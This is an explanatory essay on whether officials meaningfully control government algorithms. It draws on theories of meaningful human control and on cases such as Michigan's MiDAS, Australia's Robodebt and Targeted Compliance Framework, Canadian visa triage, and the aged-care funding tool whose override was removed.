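# Human oversight of government algorithms whose outputs are treated as final

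## What it means for an official to control a system's decision

Governments use software to help decide who receives a welfare benefit, which families a child-protection worker investigates and whether a judge releases a defendant before trial. Many laws and policies permit this only if a person oversees the system or makes the final decision, a condition usually called human oversight. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and uses the term for the judgement a person makes when an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. Public bodies hope to combine software's consistent application of rules with a person's ability to respond to circumstances the rules leave out. Whether they succeed depends on how much control the person has, and a person's signature on a decision is weak evidence of control.

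In a hypothetical benefits office, a system compares claimants' reported income with their tax records every night and proposes stopping the payment where the figures disagree. In the morning, an official opens the case, reads the proposal and a one-line reason, and signs a decision to stop or continue the payment. The letter to the claimant bears the official's name.

An output is anything the system produces about a case, such as a score, a classification, a budget or a proposed action. A recommendation is an output that proposes an action which an official may formally accept or reject. The proposal to stop a payment is a recommendation, but the mismatch score behind it is only an output, because nobody asks the official to approve it. An official is a public employee or contractor who reviews the output or signs the decision. A rejection is a decision to depart from the output, which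 much of the literature calls an override.

The official in this office has formal authority, meaning the legal or procedural right to make the decision. Effective control requires more: the ability to notice a wrong output, reject it and have the rejection change the outcome in time. An official can lose effective control even if no rule changes. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how a person may keep responsibility for the final decision while the system redistributes their attention and confidence, and so shapes their judgement. Ji also criticises writing on oversight for focusing on the professional who uses the system rather than the person whose case it is. This criticism is fair, and it is one reason to count the outcome as part of control, since noticing an error doesn't help a claimant whose payments stop anyway.

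Rubber-stamping means approving a decision without any judgement that could have led the official to reject it. A long run of approvals does not prove rubber-stamping, because an official who checks carefully and finds nothing wrong also approves every case.

In the invented office, an official reviews every proposal. Another office might let the system stop payments by itself while an official monitors it and steps in when a warning appears or complaints pile up. Under case-by-case review, nothing should happen until the official acts, but under monitoring, the output takes effect unless the official intervenes. Monitoring can let officials examine cases more carefully because they look at fewer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the preselection of outputs among the design features that can help. It also describes a technique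 in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set holds one answer, the system proceeds alone; if it holds several, a person picks among them. On certain tasks, this made joint decisions more accurate. However, whoever designs the filter also decides which mistakes the official will never see.

### Final by rule and final in practice

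Suppose that the office's officials signed 10,000 proposals last year and rejected none. Perhaps no one may change the output, because a regulation fixes the result or the software has no field for a different one. The output is then final by rule, and an official can correct a misspelt name but not the decision. Or perhaps the officials may reject any proposal but never do, in which case the output is final in practice. They may lack the time to review proposals or the knowledge to see what is wrong. Rejecting a proposal may also require them to write a report and face a supervisor, while accepting it takes one click. A burden that falls on an official only for rejecting a proposal is a deviation cost. It is also possible that all 10,000 proposals were right.

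An official's control also depends on when the review happens. A committed output is one that has taken effect, or that a rule or workflow has fixed, before an official reviews it. If a system stops a claimant's payments at midnight and the official first sees the case at nine that morning, the official is reviewing a committed output. The official may still have the authority to reverse it, but the claimant's rent may fall due before the reversal takes effect.

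Sterz and colleagues call an option a pseudo-option if a person only seems able to influence the system with it. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that by default ignores what the person does. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for fun, which nobody should want to do. In a benefits office, though, the unattractive option is sometimes the correct one, and an official who avoids it leaves a wrong decision standing. A "reject" button whose requests sit unread in a queue is also a pseudo-option, even if the staff manual explains how to use it.

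The right remedy depends on why an official cannot control the decision. Training does nothing if a regulation forbids the official to change the result, and a new legal power does little if officials already have one but no time to use it.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known standard for judging such arrangements is "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats at the United Nations, traces the demand for such control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clear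 understanding or awareness, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. An official who signs off on stopping a payment because the screen proposes it is in much the same position, although no life is at stake.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) develop a theory of what "meaningful human control" requires. They point out that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person may be unable to influence the morally important part of a process, may lack the necessary information, or may misjudge what the system can do. Their theory adapts one from the literature on free will, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that account, a person is responsible if the process that led to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone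 acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and they revise both requirements to fit it.

Tracking requires a system under meaningful human control to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the effect. This sense of "respond" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what would have happened had the facts been different. A system tracks whether a claimant has undeclared income if it would indicate undeclared income if the claimant had some, and would not if the claimant had none. A system can get most cases right without tracking. One image classifier was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but it relied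 on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits system could make the same kind of mistake by treating irregular wages as a sign of concealment. It would be right about many claimants but wrong about one whose employer pays late. The system must track reasons as well as facts, so if the law excuses late reporting after a bereavement, a bereavement should change the output.

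The tracing requirement replaces the ownership requirement. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

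The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use, and an organisation can fail this requirement without anyone behaving badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will manage its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the benefits office, the developers may know that the income match fails for people with irregular wages but expect officials to catch the errors, while the officials know that their names are on the letters but believe that the match is reliable.

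Naming an official on a decision letter is not enough to make that official responsible for the decision. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of the Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Arbitrarily declaring the safety driver responsible would not satisfy tracing, because the responsible person needs training for the role and a system that makes it feasible to act. Kozlovski also discusses a recruiter who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited but secretly biased system that gives no reasons, and reports Baum and co-authors' argument that the recruiter is not to blame for the discrimination because he was in no position to know about it. An official who signs a decision to stop a claimant's payments on the basis of a one-line reason could make the same defence, and nobody would then answer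 to the claimant for the decision.

According to the theory, a system can be under meaningful human control and still be used wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage, for example, controls the weapon and is culpable. The reasons that the system tracks can also be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator. So a ministry might have meaningful control over a benefits system while the official who signs the decisions has none.

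How far this excuses public bodies depends on a question weapons scholars have already debated. Some require a human operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Others, such as Roorda, think it is enough for commanders to follow a proper procedure when they choose to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person near the event, but doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. By the same reasoning, a legislature could control benefit decisions through well-made rules, without individual review. It could not then cite the official's signature as the safeguard, and the people who made the rules would have to understand what the system does to claimants and answer for it.

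The theory also gives officials duties. A pilot whose aircraft steers itself away from collisions should find out beforehand whether the system will allow an override when one is warranted, and designers must not make this unduly hard to find out. Similarly, a new official could reasonably ask, before signing anything, what happens to a case after a rejection.

### Four conditions for the person who oversees

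Meaningful human control is a property of a whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz and colleagues ask the narrower question of when the person overseeing a system is effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that the person is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The benefits official has it if rejecting the system's decision to stop a payment keeps the payment going. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect, but an official who sees "income mismatch" without the two figures that disagree probably has too little. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out, which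 exhaustion or a job too dull to hold anyone's attention can prevent. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, so the official wants to prevent wrongful stops while giving other interests their due. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or overlook problems it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. It can damage epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions at once.

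The first three conditions together are what philosophers ordinarily require for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, if an official lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a wrongful stop, it is unfair to blame the official for it, and the office that employs the official cannot cite them as an effective safeguard.

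*Don't blame me* (2026) reports experimental evidence that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a choice. The finding concerns how people felt about their part in a crash and does not show how well they prevented one. Still, an office that requires officials to sign decisions without giving them a meaningful choice should not expect them to feel that the decisions are theirs.

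### Whether the idea is too vague to apply

Critics of meaningful human control have long objected that no one can say what it requires, and its proponents concede much of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their paper because policy-makers and engineers had no theory they could use to derive rules or designs. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, observe that states agree that humans should remain responsible for lethal force but agree on nothing further, even among those who favour the requirement.

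Diplomacy since then has not settled the matter. In March 2026 ThePrint reported that the draft under discussion in Geneva called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". By September an expert group had agreed on a set of elements for an instrument. According to a UN transcript from that month, Turkey understands the references to control and human judgement to create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and not to require constant direct control of a weapon. Wording that states can accept on those terms does not constrain them much. In November, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

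Roff and Moyes consider the openness useful. In their view, the word "meaningful" mainly indicates that the parties still have to define the concept together, which gives them something to negotiate about. This works reasonably well for diplomats, but it is little help to a benefits office that has to design a screen by a deadline.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately use words like "sufficient" and "fitting" in their conditions for effective human oversight, because a factory robot needs a stop button while a tool that ranks university applicants may need only a way to disregard the ranking. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and calling a person effective means they are effective enough for the context. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough, which a court or an auditor would want to know. Other researchers have still found the conditions definite enough to work with. *Design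 Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects them to research on job design and argues, for instance, that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

A third reply is to break the concept into properties that engineers can build. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes four and illustrates them with automated vehicles and AI-based hiring. One is that the system has explicit limits on the situations in which it may morally operate, and stays within them. Another is that the people and the system work from compatible representations of the situation. According to the paper, a system that entirely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short. The paper leaves the metrics for these properties to be worked out for each application.

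On balance, the objection weakens the threshold for control more than the concept itself. People can agree that an official with a broken override button and no case file lacks control without agreeing on how good the file must be. However, Kozlovski has found a problem that more precision would not solve. Sometimes the relevant reasons, even when fully weighed, do not favour one course over another. For example, when a claimant reports income two weeks late during a family crisis, there are reasons for leniency and for equal treatment, and neither clearly outweighs the other. Tracking those reasons then gives no single right output for the official to defend or correct.

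### A chain of three links

When an output is plainly wrong, effective control can be written as simple arithmetic. The following illustration is not a published measure.

Effective control = (share of wrong outputs that officials notice) × (share of noticed wrong outputs that they reject) × (share of those rejections that take effect in time)

Suppose the benefits system makes 100 wrong proposals in a month. Officials notice 60 of them, reject 30 of those and sign the other 30, perhaps because each rejection needs a written justification. Of the 30 rejections, 15 reach the payment system before the claimant misses any money. Control is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%.

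The links correspond roughly to the conditions of Sterz and colleagues. Noticing depends on epistemic access and the self-control to keep paying attention, rejecting depends on self-control and fitting intentions, and the last link is causal power. Because the shares multiply, control is zero if any share is zero. A rule that forbids rejection makes the second share zero, however sharp the officials are. Training that raised the number noticed from 60 to 90 would lift control to 22.5% if the other shares stayed the same, while getting every rejection through in time would lift it to 30% without improving anyone's judgement.

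The other shares might not stay the same, because officials who learn that their rejections arrive too late may stop looking for errors. The figure also gives a week's delay the same weight as an eviction. An office would need to know which outputs were wrong to calculate it, and ordinarily it does not.

The 15% also does not reflect how officials handle correct outputs. An official who rejected every proposal would reach 100%, provided the rejections arrived in time, but would keep paying people who were not entitled to the money. Anyone measuring control therefore has to count wrongful rejections too. If the officials who corrected 15 wrong proposals also overturned 20 correct ones, the office would finish the month with 105 wrong decisions, five more than if it had followed the system every time.

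## How an output takes effect before anyone reviews it

An official may have full authority to reject an output, but the rejection can change nothing if the letter has already gone out or the money has stopped. In some Australian care assessments, the rules forbid officials to change the result, but an office can make an output final in practice without such a ban. It can act on the output first and review it only when somebody complains, hand the official a finished draft, let software choose which cases the official sees, or connect the output to other systems that act on it at once.

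### Acting first and reviewing on complaint

When a person's records don't match, the system imposes a penalty, and an official reviews the case only if the person objects. To prevent a wrongful penalty, an official would have to reject the output before the penalty is imposed, but no official is looking at the case then. Claimants therefore have to notice errors themselves, including those who have moved house and may not receive the letter about the penalty, and those who do not understand it.

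In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a fraud-detection system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. Where the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud by itself. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit, and the agency could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

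The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had issued up to August 2015. About 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. An earlier review of some 22,000 computer-only cases had found that 93% were wrong.

Human involvement may explain part of the gap between 85% and 44%, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and staff may have handled cases with better evidence. The 44% also covers only the findings that went out, leaving out any false accusations that staff rejected beforehand, so it does not measure what share of the system's errors they caught. Still, staff involvement did not reliably prevent errors, since the agency sent out wrong findings of fraud in nearly 10,000 cases where someone on staff took part.

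Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, raised debts against people who had received welfare benefits. It compared the annual income in their tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the two disagreed and the person did not supply better evidence, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but the system would calculate A$500 of undeclared income for each of those 13 fortnights and raise a debt against her.

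Under the older procedure, staff examined such mismatches and could ask employers for wage records before raising a debt. Robodebt removed that check, so people had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a presumption of correctness that shifted the burden of proof onto welfare recipients and made the debts practically impossible for poor people to challenge.

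The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 and found it neither fair nor lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The Commission also blamed careless design and the suppression of concerns. The law required the government to use what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, so an official who checked only the arithmetic of an averaged debt would have confirmed a figure with no legal basis.

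The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was examining a newer Australian scheme, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which requires job seekers to attend appointments and search for work to keep their benefits. Contractors called employment service providers set most of these tasks and record failures to complete them. Repeated failures move a person into the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the benefit is cancelled and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, investigates each of these failures and decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse.

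In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the system suspends a job seeker's payment before an official investigates the reported failure to meet a requirement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that officials investigated 18,170 failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024. They overturned 27% of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker, most often because of medical conditions or confusion about the requirement. The officials noticed and rejected errors, but only after the system had suspended the payments of people living below the poverty line.

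Suspending payments at once can be defended, because the other 73% of recorded failures stood and people have a strong reason to get in touch when their money stops. However, job seekers outside the Penalty Zone get five business days to explain themselves or meet the requirement before a suspension takes effect, so a short wait is evidently workable. The Ombudsman recommended that the agencies review immediate suspensions and ideally give people in the Penalty Zone the same five days.

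A software error dating from 2018 moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before officials had finished assessing whether they were capable of meeting their requirements. Between July and September 2024, officials carried out 3,820 of these assessments for job seekers with providers and found that 51% of the people were not capable of meeting their requirements.

### The finished draft

Some software reads a case file and drafts a decision letter with reasons, which an official then signs or replaces. The official can still stop the draft from reaching the claimant, but must reject it before signing and usually has to write a replacement. The draft is effectively final only if the workflow sends it by default when no one objects, or leaves the official no time to write another.

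An office can make some outputs final before anyone reviews them by setting too high a workload. Suppose that reading and signing a draft takes five minutes, replacing one takes 40, and an official must finish 60 cases in a seven-hour day. The official has time to replace three drafts. If ten are wrong, the schedule ensures that at least seven will be signed anyway, before the official has opened the first file. Automation bias, the draft's influence on the official's own judgement, could let through more.

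Niu finds a precedent in Ming-dynasty China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate executive power in the throne. No single ruler could process all the documents from the provinces, so a body called the Grand Secretariat developed to help. Its secretaries read each document and attached a slip of paper with a proposed reply, a practice called *piaoni*. Only the emperor could use the vermilion brush, with which he approved the proposal or wrote a different answer. He could approve a proposal with a stroke of the brush, but to reject one he had to work through the matter again and compose his own reply. According to the dynastic history that Niu quotes, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

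In what Niu calls the "Chancellor Trap", a ruler keeps the right to decide, but the people who select the information and draft the decisions gain the practical power to determine them. Niu argues that software that retrieves documents and writes drafts can put a modern official in the ruler's position.

The analogy illustrates how someone can lose control of outcomes while keeping every formal power. A plausible cause is that approving a draft takes less effort than rewriting it. But constant approval alone does not prove that the secretaries were in charge. They may have proposed what they expected the emperor to want, in which case his agreement would be a sign of his control. The analogy is also limited because an emperor could dismiss a secretary whose drafts displeased him, while a benefits official usually cannot replace the software.

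Niu's modern example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Checking every citation would have taken far more effort than accepting the fluent text. The case shows that a polished draft can get past the professional responsible for it, but we can't infer from one lawyer's brief how often government officials sign drafts that are wrong.

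Niu also presents statistics on a different question, which is how online public services relate to publicly reported AI failures. They combine a United Nations index of online services with the AI Incident Database, which collects such reports, and cover ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, the database was about ten percentage points less likely to contain any incident from that country in the following year. This estimate uses 80 observations and misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A second model meets the threshold but uses only six of the countries. Niu found no clear relationship between online services and the rate of incidents.

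These data measure whether failures became public, not whether an official could notice or reject a wrong output. Niu reads the pattern as consistent with administrations handling failures internally, but accepts that it would look the same if administrations that are more digital were safer.

### Flags and queues

Software can also determine which cases reach an official, in what order and with which evidence. It takes in applications or case records and flags some, ranks them or sends them to different teams. For a rejection of the system's output to have any effect, someone who can see the cases it passed over would have to step in at the sorting stage. If a system makes 100 errors and sends only 20 of those cases to officials, they can correct at most 20, even with perfect judgement.

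This kind of power predates software. After the An Lushan Rebellion of the eighth century, China's Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow civil service. According to Niu, the messengers gradually gained the authority to put some documents ahead of others. They could influence a decision without falsifying anything, for example by holding back a famine report until the emperor had approved a military campaign.

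Canada's immigration department uses software to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's published impact assessment of the system and a peer review by the National Research Council. The system uses a decision tree, a model that reaches a result through branching questions, to sort applications into tiers by complexity and to find some applicants eligible. It cannot refuse anyone, and officers make every final decision. When the system finds an applicant eligible, an officer still checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and may reopen the question of eligibility if something in the file affects it.

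According to the impact assessment, officers do not know the rules behind the sorting and receive no information about the system's analysis. This protects their judgement because they cannot defer to a label they never see. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, a high-risk classification stayed with families throughout the process. Niu recounts that the tax authority's system sent these families into strict enforcement and debt collection, and that the classification worked as a presumption of guilt. Case officers could review the files in theory but could not overcome that presumption in practice.

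However, officers cannot object to an analysis they cannot see. Suppose the software wrongly puts a simple application in a complex tier, where it waits longer. The officer who eventually opens it may approve the visa without learning of the mistake. Although officers have full authority over the visa, they have no control over how long the application waits. To help that applicant, the people who run the queue would have to correct the mistake while the application was still in it. The peer review endorses retraining the model every three months, which might prevent similar mistakes later but would not move an application that is already waiting.

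It is hard to tell from outside how much the tiers matter in practice, because Das and colleagues found that the assessment gives little detail on how the system defines complexity or how the sorting affects processing. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only favourable decisions. Das and colleagues compared this rating with applicants' posts on Reddit. One woman had applied for her parents to visit because she needed their support when her baby arrived in November, and she was worried about another refusal. Others compared official processing times of more than 390 days. The posts are not a representative sample and do not show that the sorting caused any particular delay, but they do show that the right decision can come too late, because a visa is often useful only until a certain date.

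Software may also select which evidence an officer sees in a case. Since 2018 the same department has used Chinook, a separate Excel-based tool that condenses visa files into summaries. Immigration lawyers and advocates complained that officers sometimes relied on these summaries and refused people in generic terms. The department maintains that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions, but this does not address the complaint. If a summary leaves out a bank statement, the officer has to open the full file to find it, and will do so only if something about the summary seems wrong.

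Public registers of government AI are of limited use for finding such arrangements. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register and found that the register obscures the human discretion needed to operate them.

### Systems that act on the output

Many outputs become inputs to other systems. In the hypothetical benefits office, a decision to stop a payment might also end a rent subsidy and send a debt to a collection agency. Each receiving system treats the decision as fact and acts on its own schedule. An official who disagrees has to stop the decision before it leaves the first system, or else correct the record in every system that has used it and reverse whatever each one did.

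Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, removing a demerit did not always reverse its effects. Providers give job seekers demerits for missed requirements, and enough demerits can put a person in the Penalty Zone. In February 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the framework's policy and software, discovered that some people had stayed in the Penalty Zone after losing a demerit, when the removal should have released them. The error affected 73 people and led to 99 incorrect financial penalties. DEWR had introduced it while fixing two earlier errors that had kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long.

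A connection between systems can also prevent a person from making a decision that the law gives them. When an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse for a third failure in the Penalty Zone, the software cancelled the person's payment immediately. Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for instance if the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

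Nobody changed the software. The Ombudsman found that officials kept recording their findings about excuses, the system still canceled payments immediately, and officials never considered the new question of whether to cancel. The workflow had a step for judging the excuse but none for deciding this. An official who wanted to show leniency would have had to intervene before entering the finding, because the entry triggered the cancellation.

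The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, 985 cancellations affected 964 people. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, about 16% of people using the employment service over roughly the same period.

The error lasted for more than two years because each group assumed another had checked. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021, while the bill was in draft. DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Later quality checks were unlikely to catch the problem because both agencies assumed automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested its software against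 its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that it also tested the software against the law.

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear at first, but found that the draft advice gave DEWR enough reason to act well before July. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

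Pausing the cancellations did not undo the earlier ones. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80 in compensation. The Ombudsman judged DEWR's approach neither fair nor reasonable, because people who sought further compensation had to track down old records to prove losses that the agencies had caused.

DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) acknowledges that the scheme needs more safeguards to ensure officials apply their discretion properly. The government set aside A$44 million for compensation and repairs. Most of it will pay for human decision-makers to consider people's circumstances before any cut to their payments, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Shepparton News reports that DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the department needed an extended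 period to fix the system.

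## Australian care assessments in which officials may not change the result

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has calculated how much government funding older Australians receive for ongoing help at home. An official has formal authority to make the decision and signs it, but by law cannot set a higher or lower level than the algorithm produced. This differs from Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, where officials had legal discretion but the software gave them no chance to use it.

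### How the tool sets a level of funding

The Support at Home programme pays for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that older people can stay out of residential care. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that the programme has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. A one-level mistake can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

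Contractors carry out the assessments. According to *Aged care single assessment system*, a note by the Australian National Audit Office, the health department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for this work in December 2024. An assessor visits or telephones the older person and enters answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire with 11 clinically validated tests that the assessor uses as needed. An assessment delegate, the official with the legal power to decide, then approves the services and signs for the level of funding.

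*Dot points on override*, a set of emails and talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing disclosed under freedom-of-information law, describes how the algorithm converts the answers into a level. The algorithm first accounts for what the person can do unaided, and then for how well their existing help meets their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help. Suppose a woman with early dementia cannot shower alone, and her daughter helps her every morning. The difficulty with showering counts at the first step and the daughter's help at the second, while the dementia might count at the third.

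The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps. The third uses regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight. An official noted in an October 2025 email that the Rules do not contain these equations. A separate algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

Assessors can also type notes in free-text fields, for example that the daughter is about to move abroad. These notes do not enter the calculation, so they cannot change how much money the person gets. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, told a Senate inquiry that the assessor runs the algorithm, learns the level, and then uses the notes to write a support plan with the older person, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor's judgement can therefore influence how the person spends the money.

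The software still has an override function. Officials may use it to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or to recommend residential care if they are not also recommending ongoing home support. They may not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support, and the department's prepared answers allow no exception for First Nations people. Anyone who uses the function must give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" while people adjusted.

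### When officials lost the override

Accounts differ on when the ability to override the algorithm was removed. HelloCare (2026), a news site for the aged care sector, writes that it quietly disappeared when the programme launched in November 2025. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, places the removal before the launch. Officials' testimony and the released documents suggest that the government decided on the removal well before most assessors heard of it.

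The department began developing prototypes of the tool in 2020. In 2022 it ran a small trial in which assessors questioned actors playing older people, and Atkinson told the senators that the override was available then. A three-month national trial followed in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. The department asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether these data were good enough to build a classification system. The department had not yet decided how far a human decision-maker would keep final responsibility for funding.

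Taylor Fry reviewed a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining anyone's funding. It considered such a period prudent before full implementation. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and it urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone. It also found little data for some assessment tools. Assessors had used the incontinence and depression scales with fewer than 3% of people, probably because few met the criteria, and had seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial.

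The Medical Republic reported that the inquiry heard the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, but the quotations in the article don't confirm that timing. Greg Pugh, who runs the department's home support division, dated the decision to use an algorithm to that budget. Asked about the override, he said only that the decision to remove it was "made by government".

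A departmental email of 14 October 2025 stated that delegates are legally required to follow the criteria in the rules when they choose a level. On 31 October, the day before the programme began, the department planned to release a new assessment manual and telephone the assessment organisations about it. According to the call script, the manual had "clarified" when officials may override the algorithm. But the same document included a question for staff to prepare for that begins, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". For assessors who had expected to keep an override, the change came in November, but the government had evidently decided on it earlier.

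The department answered that the algorithm rests on more than 22,000 assessments. This is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because Taylor Fry had judged the data for a system in which a person still made the funding decision. According to the Hindustan Times article, developers would ideally check which services lead to good results for people with different needs, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. Experts instead used people's answers to estimate how much support each person would need. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had been turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

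### Running the algorithm as a decision

At the Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if the delegate could not change the result. Atkinson replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the assessment accurately represents the person.

The calculation can be written as

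funding level = f(answers)

where f is the algorithm and the answers are what the assessor enters. A level can be wrong because an answer is wrong, or because f gives too much or too little weight to correct answers. Atkinson's description gives the delegate control over the answers and none over f.

Delegates' control over the answers is useful. If an assessor records that a man can dress himself when he cannot, a delegate who notices can have the answer corrected, and the man's level may rise. A delegate who finds an error after signing can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. Pugh said the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it", which is a fair reason to have a trained person check that information.

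When every answer in an assessment is right but the resulting level is still too low, the delegate has no effective control over the error. Confirming the assessment produces the low level, and the delegate can refuse to confirm it only by claiming that an accurate record is inaccurate. The delegate is deciding whether to confirm the record of a person's needs, which affects the outcome only indirectly. Whether the law should still regard the delegate as the maker of the funding decision is a separate question.

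The tool does make errors even when the assessor's answers are accurate, at least in setting priority. Liao reports that it repeatedly underrated the urgency of motor neurone disease cases, in which people deteriorate quickly. An assessor could record such a person's present abilities perfectly, and the tool could still put them in the wrong queue. The department could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged a result, so there is no count of the cases in which a trained person thought the algorithm was wrong.

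The arrangement also gives assessors a reason to distort the answers. Many questions leave room for judgement, and an assessor who thinks a level is too low could change borderline answers to show greater need. The assessor would then be using discretion without leaving any record of having rejected the original result. There is no evidence of how often this happens. An override with a written reason would be easier to audit.

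If the human safeguard is checking the inputs, the people who enter and check them need to be competent. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying a Guardian report, says the Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that the department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

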